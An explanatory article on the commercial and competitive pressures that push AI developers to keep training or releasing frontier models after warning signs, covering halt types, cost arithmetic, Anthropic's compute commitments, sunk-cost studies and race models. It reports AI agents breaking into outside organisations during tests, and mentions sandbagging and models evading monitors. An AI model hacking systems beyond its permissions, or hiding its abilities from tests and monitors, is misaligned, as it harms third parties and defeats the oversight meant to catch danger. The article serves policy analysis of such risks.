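# Commercial and competitive pressures against halting a frontier AI model after warning signs

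## What counts as a warning sign, and what would halting mean?

Commercial and competitive pressures against halting are the reasons an AI company may have to continue with a model after seeing evidence that it is dangerous. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The same skills can do damage, since a model that helps defenders find security flaws can also help thieves find them.

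A warning sign is evidence from a test, an incident or a crossed threshold that a model may cause serious harm. A halt is any deliberate stop or delay: postponing or pausing training, withholding or restricting a release, or withdrawing a product. A halt is unilateral if one developer halts while its rivals continue. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. One example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), limits "severe harm" to the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

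### Where a developer can stop

A developer can stop a frontier model at any of several stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a large amount of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the second stage, the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model, comes next and often begins before any public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, describes different protections for different stages. During research, the company keeps models in sealed test environments, or sandboxes. During internal use, it tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and monitors the model closely. Once outsiders have access, it adds defences against misuse.

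Stopping before pretraining is the cleanest halt, since no new model yet exists to misbehave or be stolen. Anthropic did this in late 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next Claude model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific incident prompted the decision. During such a delay, the company can still sell and use its older models and train them further with RL. Evidence for halting at this point also has to come from those older models, because there is no new model to test.

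RL is a riskier stage at which to pause a model, because the model is learning to run code and use tools, sometimes within reach of outside networks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counted frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk work for that reason. It also announced a partial pause, in which OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and held back its largest planned run, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

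Internal deployment is easy to forget because no customer sees it. The developer's engineers use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, often with access to systems that customers' copies can't reach. If a company withholds a model from sale but keeps using it internally, it removes the risk of misuse by outsiders but not the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Only a halt on internal use addresses that risk. Anthropic has adopted a short one, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

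Withholding or restricting a release is the kind of halt the public is most likely to notice. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, because it feared the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026), no AI company had taken that approach with a new model before. Under a restricted release, the developer and the chosen customers can still use the model. The trained model could also still be stolen, since it remains on the company's servers.

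After release, a developer can still withdraw the product, cut off particular users or switch off particular features. A company that sells access through its own servers can close that access, but one that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot recall the copies. Some of the burden of a withdrawal falls on customers who have built their work on the model, and the developer may well keep using the model internally.

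Companies tend to prefer the narrowest halt available. OpenAI's framework commits its safety advisers to look for steps "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" that still reduce the risk. An announced "pause" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models it covered and what continued.

### Four kinds of warning sign

The clearest warning sign is an incident in which a model has already done something harmful or unauthorised. Several occurred in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further break-ins that Meta disclosed in August and Google in September.

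A company can hardly deny such an event, but it can dispute the cause. Axios noted that Anthropic's models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by an outside security firm. If the test set-up was at fault, a better sandbox will fix the problem. But if the model itself is at fault because it breaks into strangers' computers whenever a barrier fails, the case for stopping its training is much stronger. Incidents can also come to light late. Google's disclosure concerned break-ins from May and, according to KTVU, followed an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

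Warning signs can include bad test results that come before any damage. Developers test a model's capabilities, such as whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and its tendencies, such as whether it deceives the people overseeing it. For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets in advance the score that should cause concern. It can follow these with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks staged by experts. An automated test measures only a proxy for the danger, so it can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and prompting may draw out more later.

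A crossed threshold is a test result for which the developer has set a consequence in advance. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, placed Astra at that level, the first model the company had put there.

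*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists conditions for halting development among the features that several companies' policies share. Such promises usually hold only until safeguards are ready, so they delay a model without forbidding it, and the company that made them can rewrite them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version replaced that automatic trigger with what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called more flexible responses.

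The last kind of warning sign is a developer's inability to tell whether its model is safe. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level, though it had not yet concluded that the model had. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company nevertheless paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

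Under an ordinary threshold, training continues unless someone shows a danger. Treating ignorance as a warning sign reverses that burden of proof. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. One reason for the stricter standard is sandbagging, the possibility that a model performs differently under test than in real use, which would make a clean test result weak evidence of safety.

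OpenAI already applies the same logic on a small scale. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert about a model's activity, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

### Who can order a halt

Staff on duty can stop a single run, but company leaders make the larger decisions. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee has final authority. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test reports and makes recommendations, which the leadership can approve or reject. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board of directors can review decisions, and the board is the only body inside the company with the formal power to reverse them. The person who weighs a warning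 sign is thus also responsible for the company's growth.

Anthropic's first policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, and GovAI says later versions kept it, at least until the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, who will have access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such outsiders can make a danger harder to ignore, but that is not the same as being able to stop a training run.

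### When halting pays

Whoever decides has to weigh a fairly certain cost against an uncertain harm. A simple rule sets out the trade. Let p be the probability of the harm if the developer carries on, and L the loss if the harm occurs. Let r be the share of that probability which the halt removes, and C the cost of halting. Carrying on has an expected loss of p × L. Halting costs C and leaves some of the risk in place, so its expected cost is C + p × (1 − r) × L. Subtract one from the other, and halting pays if

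p × r × L > C

Solving the same condition for the probability of harm gives p > C ÷ (r × L). The right-hand side is the halting threshold, above which a halt is worth its cost.

In an invented example, a halt would cost $2 billion and remove the whole risk, so r is 1. If the harm occurred, the developer would lose $50 billion and society as a whole would lose $1 trillion. The developer's halting threshold is therefore 2 ÷ 50, or 4%, and society's is 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2%. If the evidence points to a 1% chance of harm, halting saves the developer an expected $0.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion cost, so it carries on. The same halt saves society an expected $10 billion. At any probability between 0.2% and 4%, a developer that reads the evidence correctly and cares only about its own money will continue when everyone else would want it to stop.

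Most of the gap comes from harm to others. When a model breaks into a stranger's computers or helps someone make a weapon, the victims are mostly outside the company, and the company pays only what courts, regulators or customers make it pay. Lawsuits can shift some of the loss back to the company. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported. But a claimant has to show who caused what, which may be hard when an attacker has used several models or the damage has spread through many firms.

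Limited liability caps what a successful lawsuit can recover, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If a company with $50 billion in assets owes $1 trillion in damages, it goes bankrupt, and the victims go without the other $950 billion. Larger companies can pay more. Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 alone raised $81 billion, according to WPXI, so real developers may have more at stake than the hypothetical one. If the developer in the example had $500 billion to lose, its threshold would fall to 0.4%, still twice society's.

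Insurance could in principle close part of the remaining gap. An insurer that covered the full loss would charge a premium that rose with the danger, so the developer would pay for the risk before any harm occurred. However, insurers cap their cover and tend to exclude losses they cannot price, and an unprecedented harm has no claims history from which to price it. The premium therefore does not reflect the losses left uncovered. Even for covered losses, a premium that ignores the developer's conduct does not reward caution.

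The example also uses the same C for the developer and society, which is a simplification. When customers leave for a rival, the rival gains the revenue the developer loses, so society loses less than the developer does. But people who go without a useful model lose benefits that don't appear in the developer's accounts.

Each term in the rule is open to dispute. People can disagree about what a delay costs and whether C should include money already spent. The size of r depends largely on rivals, since a halt removes little danger if another company soon builds the same thing. How much of L the developer bears depends on how far investors and governments hold it responsible for damage to others. And p is rarely measured, which leaves room for both honest doubt and wishful thinking.

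The rule doesn't account well for reputation or for imitation by rivals. A halt can hurt a developer's reputation with customers who want the newest model, or earn it a reputation for care. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies become more interested in that practice. If that also holds for halts, a halt that rivals imitate would cost less and remove more risk than a calculation for a single company would suggest. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and the claim is hard to check.

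A different objection is ethical. The rule lets a developer expose people to a risk of death whenever stopping would be expensive enough, and many would say that no saving justifies imposing such a risk on people who never agreed to it. Companies themselves do not always make stopping depend on cost. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and he does not mention cost as a factor. OpenAI's rule for the Critical level has no cost term either, although the company's leadership keeps the right to accept whatever risk remains after safeguards.

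Expected-loss calculations are hard to apply to extinction. If the loss L is infinite, any probability above zero calls for a halt, however weak the evidence. If L is finite, the answer depends on the value of all future human life, which no one knows how to set. Expected loss is also a better guide for someone who faces many gambles and survives the bad ones. The possibility of extinction doesn't change the developer's financial calculation, because limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than their investment. In purely financial terms, a catastrophe that bankrupts the company and one that kills everyone count the same for them.

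## What does a halt cost, and does money already spent matter?

In the halting rule, C stands for everything a developer gives up by stopping: the work its computers would have done, the income delayed by a new model's later release, and any lead over rivals it loses in the meantime. Outsiders mostly had to guess at these amounts until Anthropic decided to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is the prospectus a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale. Anthropic amended it in November to fill in figures it had left blank.

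### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times that of a year earlier. In the third quarter alone it was $17.0 billion, or roughly $1.3 billion a week. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

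The net loss was far larger, at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of it was an accounting loss that used no cash. Investors hold notes and other instruments whose value rises with the company's, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes about $94.3 billion of the loss to that rise. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). It had therefore used only about $9.4 billion of its investors' money since its founding in 2021.

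Its promises to spend are much larger, and reports of their size vary widely. The October filing left the table of contractual obligations blank, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) noted, so journalists had to add up individual contracts. Some counted only purchases from cloud companies, which rent out computers in their own data centres. Others added leases of chips, or spending that Anthropic expects but has not promised. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reported the *Wall Street Journal*'s count, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compared those of Reuters and MarketWatch. *Fortune* published two counts on the same day, in Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

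| Total | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, from a draft prospectus | thezvi |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases from the main suppliers | Kahn |
| At least $518 billion | Expected infrastructure spending over a decade, about 80% of it owed regardless of use or impossible to cancel | IBTimes UK |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed agreements plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
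| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| Up to $807 billion | Commitments and possible further spending, on differing terms | IBTimes UK |
| $895.4 billion | All signed purchase commitments and leases, from the 2 November amendment | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same measure in the 10 November amendment | Observer |

The last two are Anthropic's own totals. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion under arrangements with no fixed sum.

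Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the November figure can be terminated or depends on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. That leaves about $680 billion that Anthropic would find hard to escape. The firmest part is the $276.2 billion minimum that Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds up for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic owes that money whether or not it uses the machines, although it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

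OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It has confidentially filed for a share sale, which chief executive Sam Altman has said will not take place in 2026. In November 2025 Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a sum that mixed binding contracts with looser agreements. The contracts announced that year included $250 billion with Microsoft, a reported $300 billion with Oracle and $38 billion with Amazon. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. That target is not binding, and neither it nor the $1.4 trillion figure shows how much OpenAI would owe if it stopped training now.

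### Six weeks of capacity

Anthropic rents data centres full of Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The fee will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to the passage of the filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is $37.2 billion a year, or about $4.3 billion for six weeks. Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks, though that model may not have trained on these machines.

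Anthropic owes the $4.3 billion fee for six weeks of machine time whether or not it trains a model, so the fee is not a cost of halting for those weeks. The halt costs the company the value of the work the machines would have done. If six weeks of training were worth $5 billion to Anthropic (an invented figure), leaving the machines idle would cost it $5 billion. If it moved them to other work worth $4 billion, the halt would cost $1 billion.

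Anthropic could probably move much of its capacity to other work. It runs its computing as a single pool shared by all its work, and it says customer demand exceeds what it can supply. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that less than a third of the company's computing bill in the first half of the year went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. A pause in training would free machines to serve customers whom the company now turns away or serves on expensive short-term rentals. Anthropic has also built software that assigns work to different makes of chip.

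The machines would not transfer perfectly to other work. A cluster built for one huge training run has costly high-speed links between its chips, and answering customers' questions makes little use of them. Customers would also have to want the extra capacity at current prices, and a large enough halt would exhaust that demand. A halt that covered every kind of research would leave fewer useful jobs for the machines.

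The cost of a halt also depends on contract terms. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. If Amazon measures the shortfall only over the whole term, Anthropic could use fewer machines for six weeks and make up the spending later. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contracts on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), so the earliest exits would come around late April and late June. That is too slow to help with a six-week halt, but in a halt of several years Anthropic could save about $37 billion a year by leaving. It might then struggle to get the machines back. Musk has already said SpaceX would be willing to reclaim them.

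A long halt would also strain Anthropic's finances, while a short one would not. Six weeks of the SpaceXAI fee equal about 3% of the $132 billion the company held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If a longer halt froze revenue at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, but its commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. The gap of roughly $49 billion a year would use up the $132 billion in under three years, before counting wages or any other cost. This overstates the problem somewhat, since some of the commitments are conditional and the company raised more money in November. Still, Anthropic says in the filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

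### Late income and a shorter lead

Because the older models stay on sale during a delay, the company loses only the extra income the new model would have earned. An outsider can at best estimate a range for that loss. At the low end, it is zero, if Anthropic already sells all its capacity. At the high end, the delay pushes back all of the company's later growth by six weeks. Revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. At that pace, a six-week delay would leave revenue about 16% lower at any given date, or about $2.8 billion lower over a quarter the size of Anthropic's third.

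The loss would be larger if the company withdrew a model already on sale. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Some would switch to an older Claude model, but others would switch to a competitor. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers.

If rivals keep going, a halt also shortens the developer's lead, or lengthens its lag, by up to the length of the halt. How much money the developer loses as a result depends on how closely the models are matched. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled relative to OpenAI because customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, a weaker position can affect revenue within months. But he also mentions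 complaints about Anthropic's data-retention rules and claims that demand dips in summer, and the shortage of computing power must have limited sales as well, so we can't tell from that quarter what a lost week of lead is worth.

Halting internal deployment also deprives a developer's own engineers of the new model. In September, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). During a wait such as Anthropic's 14-day one, its engineers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. That loss may be modest for a minor update and large for a model that can do work its predecessor could not.

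### Monitoring instead of halting

A developer that doesn't want to stop can pay to monitor the model more closely, usually by having another model review what it does and raise an alert when something looks wrong. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model being monitored. For the $4.3 billion of capacity in the example, that would be about $0.9 billion.

Monitoring and halting are then rival ways of reducing the same risk, and halting is worth choosing only if the extra safety justifies the extra cost:

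p × (share removed by halting − share removed by monitoring) × L > cost of halting − cost of monitoring

This example keeps the developer's loss L at $50 billion, as in the earlier one, and assumes that the halt leads to a complete fix while monitoring removes an invented 70% of the risk. If the halted machines stand idle, halting costs $4.1 billion more than monitoring and removes an extra 30% of the risk, so the developer should prefer it only if the probability of harm is above about 27%. If the machines move to other work, halting costs only $0.1 billion more and the threshold falls below 1%.

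The result also depends heavily on how well monitoring works. If monitoring removed 95% of the risk, the threshold would exceed 100%, so the idle halt would never be worth its cost to this developer. A company that is too confident in its monitors will therefore reject halts it should choose, even if its estimate of the danger is right. Monitoring also does little against a model that can recognise and evade it, so the remaining risk may be the most serious part.

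### Why past spending should not count

None of these costs includes what the developer has already spent on the model. That money is a sunk cost, which the developer cannot recover by stopping. It adds equally to the expected cost of continuing and of halting, so it doesn't affect which is lower. The halting rule is therefore the same whether the developer has spent $10 million or $10 billion.

Money that the developer owes under an unbreakable contract drops out in the same way, since the developer pays it in either case. Yet such a contract still changes the decision, because it removes a saving that halting would otherwise bring. Suppose that two developers each plan six weeks of training worth $5 billion to them, on machines that cost $4.3 billion. One can stop paying when it stops training. The other owes the fee regardless. Using the invented $50 billion loss again, and a halt that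 removes the whole risk, their positions look like this:

| Developer's position | Cost of the halt | Halting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stops paying for the machines | $0.7 billion | 1.4% |
| Owes the fee and moves the machines to work worth $4 billion | $1 billion | 2% |
| Owes the fee and leaves the machines idle | $5 billion | 10% |

No one in the table reasons incorrectly. The developer with the fixed contract can train for another six weeks without paying more for machines, so continuing really is cheaper. If the company made a mistake, it was signing the contract without asking how it would affect a later decision to stop. Flexible capacity was available at a higher price. Anthropic's short-term rentals cost much more than its long contracts, and part of that premium buys the freedom to stop renting.

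### Do people count it anyway?

Psychologists have found that people often let past spending influence their decisions. The related tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in is called escalation of commitment. The best-known experiment on it appears in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by Barry Staw, an American researcher in organisational behaviour. He had 240 business students play the financial head of an invented company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would get $10 million of research money, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. They all then learned how the divisions had performed and divided another $20 million between the two.

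Students who had chosen a division and then seen it do badly gave it about $13 million of the second sum on average, compared with $8 million to $10 million in the other groups. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that people invest more to prove that their first choice was right. If this applies to AI companies, the executive who approved a training run is the wrong person to judge a warning sign about it.

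Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer more directly tested the effect of past spending in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked people to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper radar-evading plane. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money to finish. When the question didn't mention earlier spending, only 10 of 60 people would have put $1 million into such a plane.

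They also ran an experiment with real money, in which people buying season tickets at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price went to an average of 4.1 plays, while those with a discount went to 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half.

The plane experiment can't separate the effect of money spent from the effect of being nearly finished, because a company that has spent 90% of its budget has also done most of the work. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two separately in a 1993 study and found that closeness to completion mattered far more than the amount spent. This finding may be more relevant to frontier models, because a model is almost ready when testing just before release turns up a warning sign, and a manager may want to finish it even without thinking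 about what it has cost.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman, Conlon and two colleagues, pooled decades of research on escalation. It grouped the possible causes into features of the project, the psychology of the decision-maker, the social setting and the structure of the organisation. Sunk costs and personal responsibility for the first decision were both associated with more escalation across the studies. However, many of the studies asked students to make imaginary decisions, which also limits the pooled results.

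Some attempts to reproduce the effects have failed. In 1993, Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek reported little sign of escalation among 365 subjects in seven comparisons, some of them based on Staw's original design. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold a water-purifying product door to door and gave buyers random surprise discounts, so that people who had agreed to the same price paid different amounts. Those who paid more were no more likely to use the product. But a large project led by Richard Klein, published in 2014, repeated classic experiments in 36 samples and found a small sunk-cost effect. Participants said whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather with a ticket they had bought or been given.

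Experience and clear feedback seem to weaken the effect. Garland and two colleagues asked petroleum geologists in 1990 whether to keep drilling after a series of dry wells. The more money had gone into dry wells, the less willing the geologists were to pay for another. They sensibly treated past failures as evidence about the oil field.

### When persisting is rational, or pays the manager

Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it is often reasonable to consider past spending. Past investment can be informative, since a project with years of work behind it may be close to succeeding. Seeing projects through can earn a person or company a reputation for reliability that attracts partners. A company that has spent most of its budget may be unable to afford an alternative, so finishing the current project is the best option left.

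All of these apply to AI developers to some extent. A developer that has trained most of a model may need only a little more computing to finish it, and one that often abandons models may have trouble keeping customers who plan around its releases. But these are reasons to expect a model to be commercially valuable, not evidence about whether it is safe. A company that has spent $1 billion on a model has no more reason to doubt a test that finds it dangerous than a company that has spent $1 million.

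A study of drug companies suggests that managers may also persist for reasons of their own. *Organizational Scope and Investment*, a 2004 paper by Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein, compares established companies with young ones that had not yet brought a drug to market, using 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Drugs go through three main phases of trials, starting with small tests of safety and ending with large tests of whether the drug works.

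The young companies were more likely to move a drug from phase I into phase II, but their drugs had much weaker results in phase II and were less likely to reach phase III or win approval. The pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with one viable drug were reluctant to give it up because the company had few other prospects, while managers at established companies could drop a weak candidate and turn to another. This is a conflict between managers and shareholders, who would have been better off if the companies had stopped sooner, and it can arise even when no one is confused about sunk costs.

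Like the young drug companies, Anthropic and OpenAI depend heavily on one line of products, and Anthropic has plenty of cash. Google and Meta can rely on advertising revenue. The comparison would suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are slower than Google and Meta to drop a doubtful model. But it has limits, because an AI company can drop one model and sell its predecessor, which a company with a single unproven drug cannot do. A dangerous model may also be highly profitable, whereas a drug that fails its trials is commercially worthless.

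### Is there evidence from AI companies?

That last difference also makes the research on escalation hard to apply to AI. The students in Staw's experiment put money into a division that was doing badly. A developer that continues with a model after a warning sign usually expects the model to sell well, and the ability that alarms its safety staff may be the same one that customers want. Expected profit is enough to explain the decision, even if past spending has no influence.

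There is no direct evidence that sunk cost has influenced an AI developer's decision about whether to halt a model. Showing it would require comparing models with similar prospects and warning signs but different past spending, to see whether developers were more likely to go ahead with the expensive ones, but companies rarely publish what a single model cost. An executive's statement would not settle the matter either, because people seldom give sunk cost as their reason and may not notice its influence.

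Companies have also shelved models after spending heavily on them. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal safety tests. In 2025 Meta held back Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because of disappointing performance, according to press reports. Past spending could still influence such decisions without deciding the outcome, for example by making a company wait longer or demand stronger evidence before it gives up an expensive model.

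Shelving a model may also waste less money than it seems to. A developer can reuse the data, the code and often the pretrained model itself in a successor. Mowshowitz was already expecting a version 6.2 of Astra within weeks of the news that OpenAI had shelved 6.1. If some of the work carries over, the company recovers part of its investment, so the decision is weaker evidence that it can write off a sunk cost.

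Anthropic's past spending is unlikely to be its main source of pressure against a halt. That spending is tiny compared with the payments still to come, which depend on revenue the company has yet to earn.

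## Does the presence of rivals make it rational to continue?

In the halting rule, rivals raise C, the cost of halting, because they can win customers while the developer is stopped. They also lower r, the share of the danger that a halt removes, because they may cause the harm that the developer stopped to prevent. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that as a result no company would want to slow down first, even if they all agreed that a slowdown would make AI safer.

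### How much danger does one halt remove?

Suppose two developers each run an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe (all numbers here are invented). The chance that neither causes one is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the joint risk is 9.75%. If one developer halts, the risk falls to 5%. The halt removes 4.75 of the 9.75 percentage points, so r is about 0.49. With the $2 billion cost and $50 billion loss used earlier, the halting threshold rises from 4% to about 8%.

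This is a weaker reason to continue than it sounds, because the risk the developer compares with the threshold nearly doubles too. Without a rival, the developer compares a 5% risk with a 4% threshold and halts. With one, it compares 9.75% with about 8% and still halts. Halting saves an expected $2.5 billion without the rival and $2.4 billion with it. A rival whose risk is separate from the developer's own therefore hardly weakens the case for stopping.

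The argument is much stronger when the rival would cause the same harm anyway. If criminals can choose among several equally good hacking models, withdrawing one changes little, and r is near 0. The same is true if another company has already published the weights of a similar model. But r is near 1 when the danger is specific to one model, such as a habit of breaking out of its sandbox, or when the developer is so far ahead that no one else can build an equivalent soon. If the loss the developer fears is a lawsuit over its own model, the rival's model is irrelevant.

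r can even be negative. If the halted developer's customers moved to a careless rival, and the rival's risk rose from 5% to 10% as a result, the halt would leave the world with slightly more danger than the original 9.75%. To use this argument honestly, a developer needs some evidence about who would take its place and how much worse they would be.

Rodriguez argues that the pressure will grow as AI models do more of the research. Today a month's pause puts a developer about a month behind. If a rival's models could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running around the clock, the rival might make several months' progress in that time and widen the gap further as its models improved. This process, in which AI models build more capable successors and progress may speed up, is called recursive self-improvement. Rodriguez concedes that no one knows whether it would happen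 this way. Recursive self-improvement would also make the models more dangerous, so p and L would rise along with C.

### A race in which safety costs speed

So far the developers' risks have been fixed, but a developer in a race may also cut its precautions to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that choice in *Racing to the precipice*. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

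A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and µ and e both equal 1. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, each wins half the time. A team that lowered its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01. Each extra win is worth 0.5, because the AI succeeds half the time, so the gain is 0.005. But the team would also add 0.01 of risk to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

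The chance of disaster is then 50%. Both teams would be better off if both chose complete safety, since each would have a 50% chance of building a successful AI instead of 25%, but either could then gain by being slightly less safe.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give the following chances of disaster for this case and three variations on it.

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
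|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, as does a higher µ, which makes skill matter more than risk-taking. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

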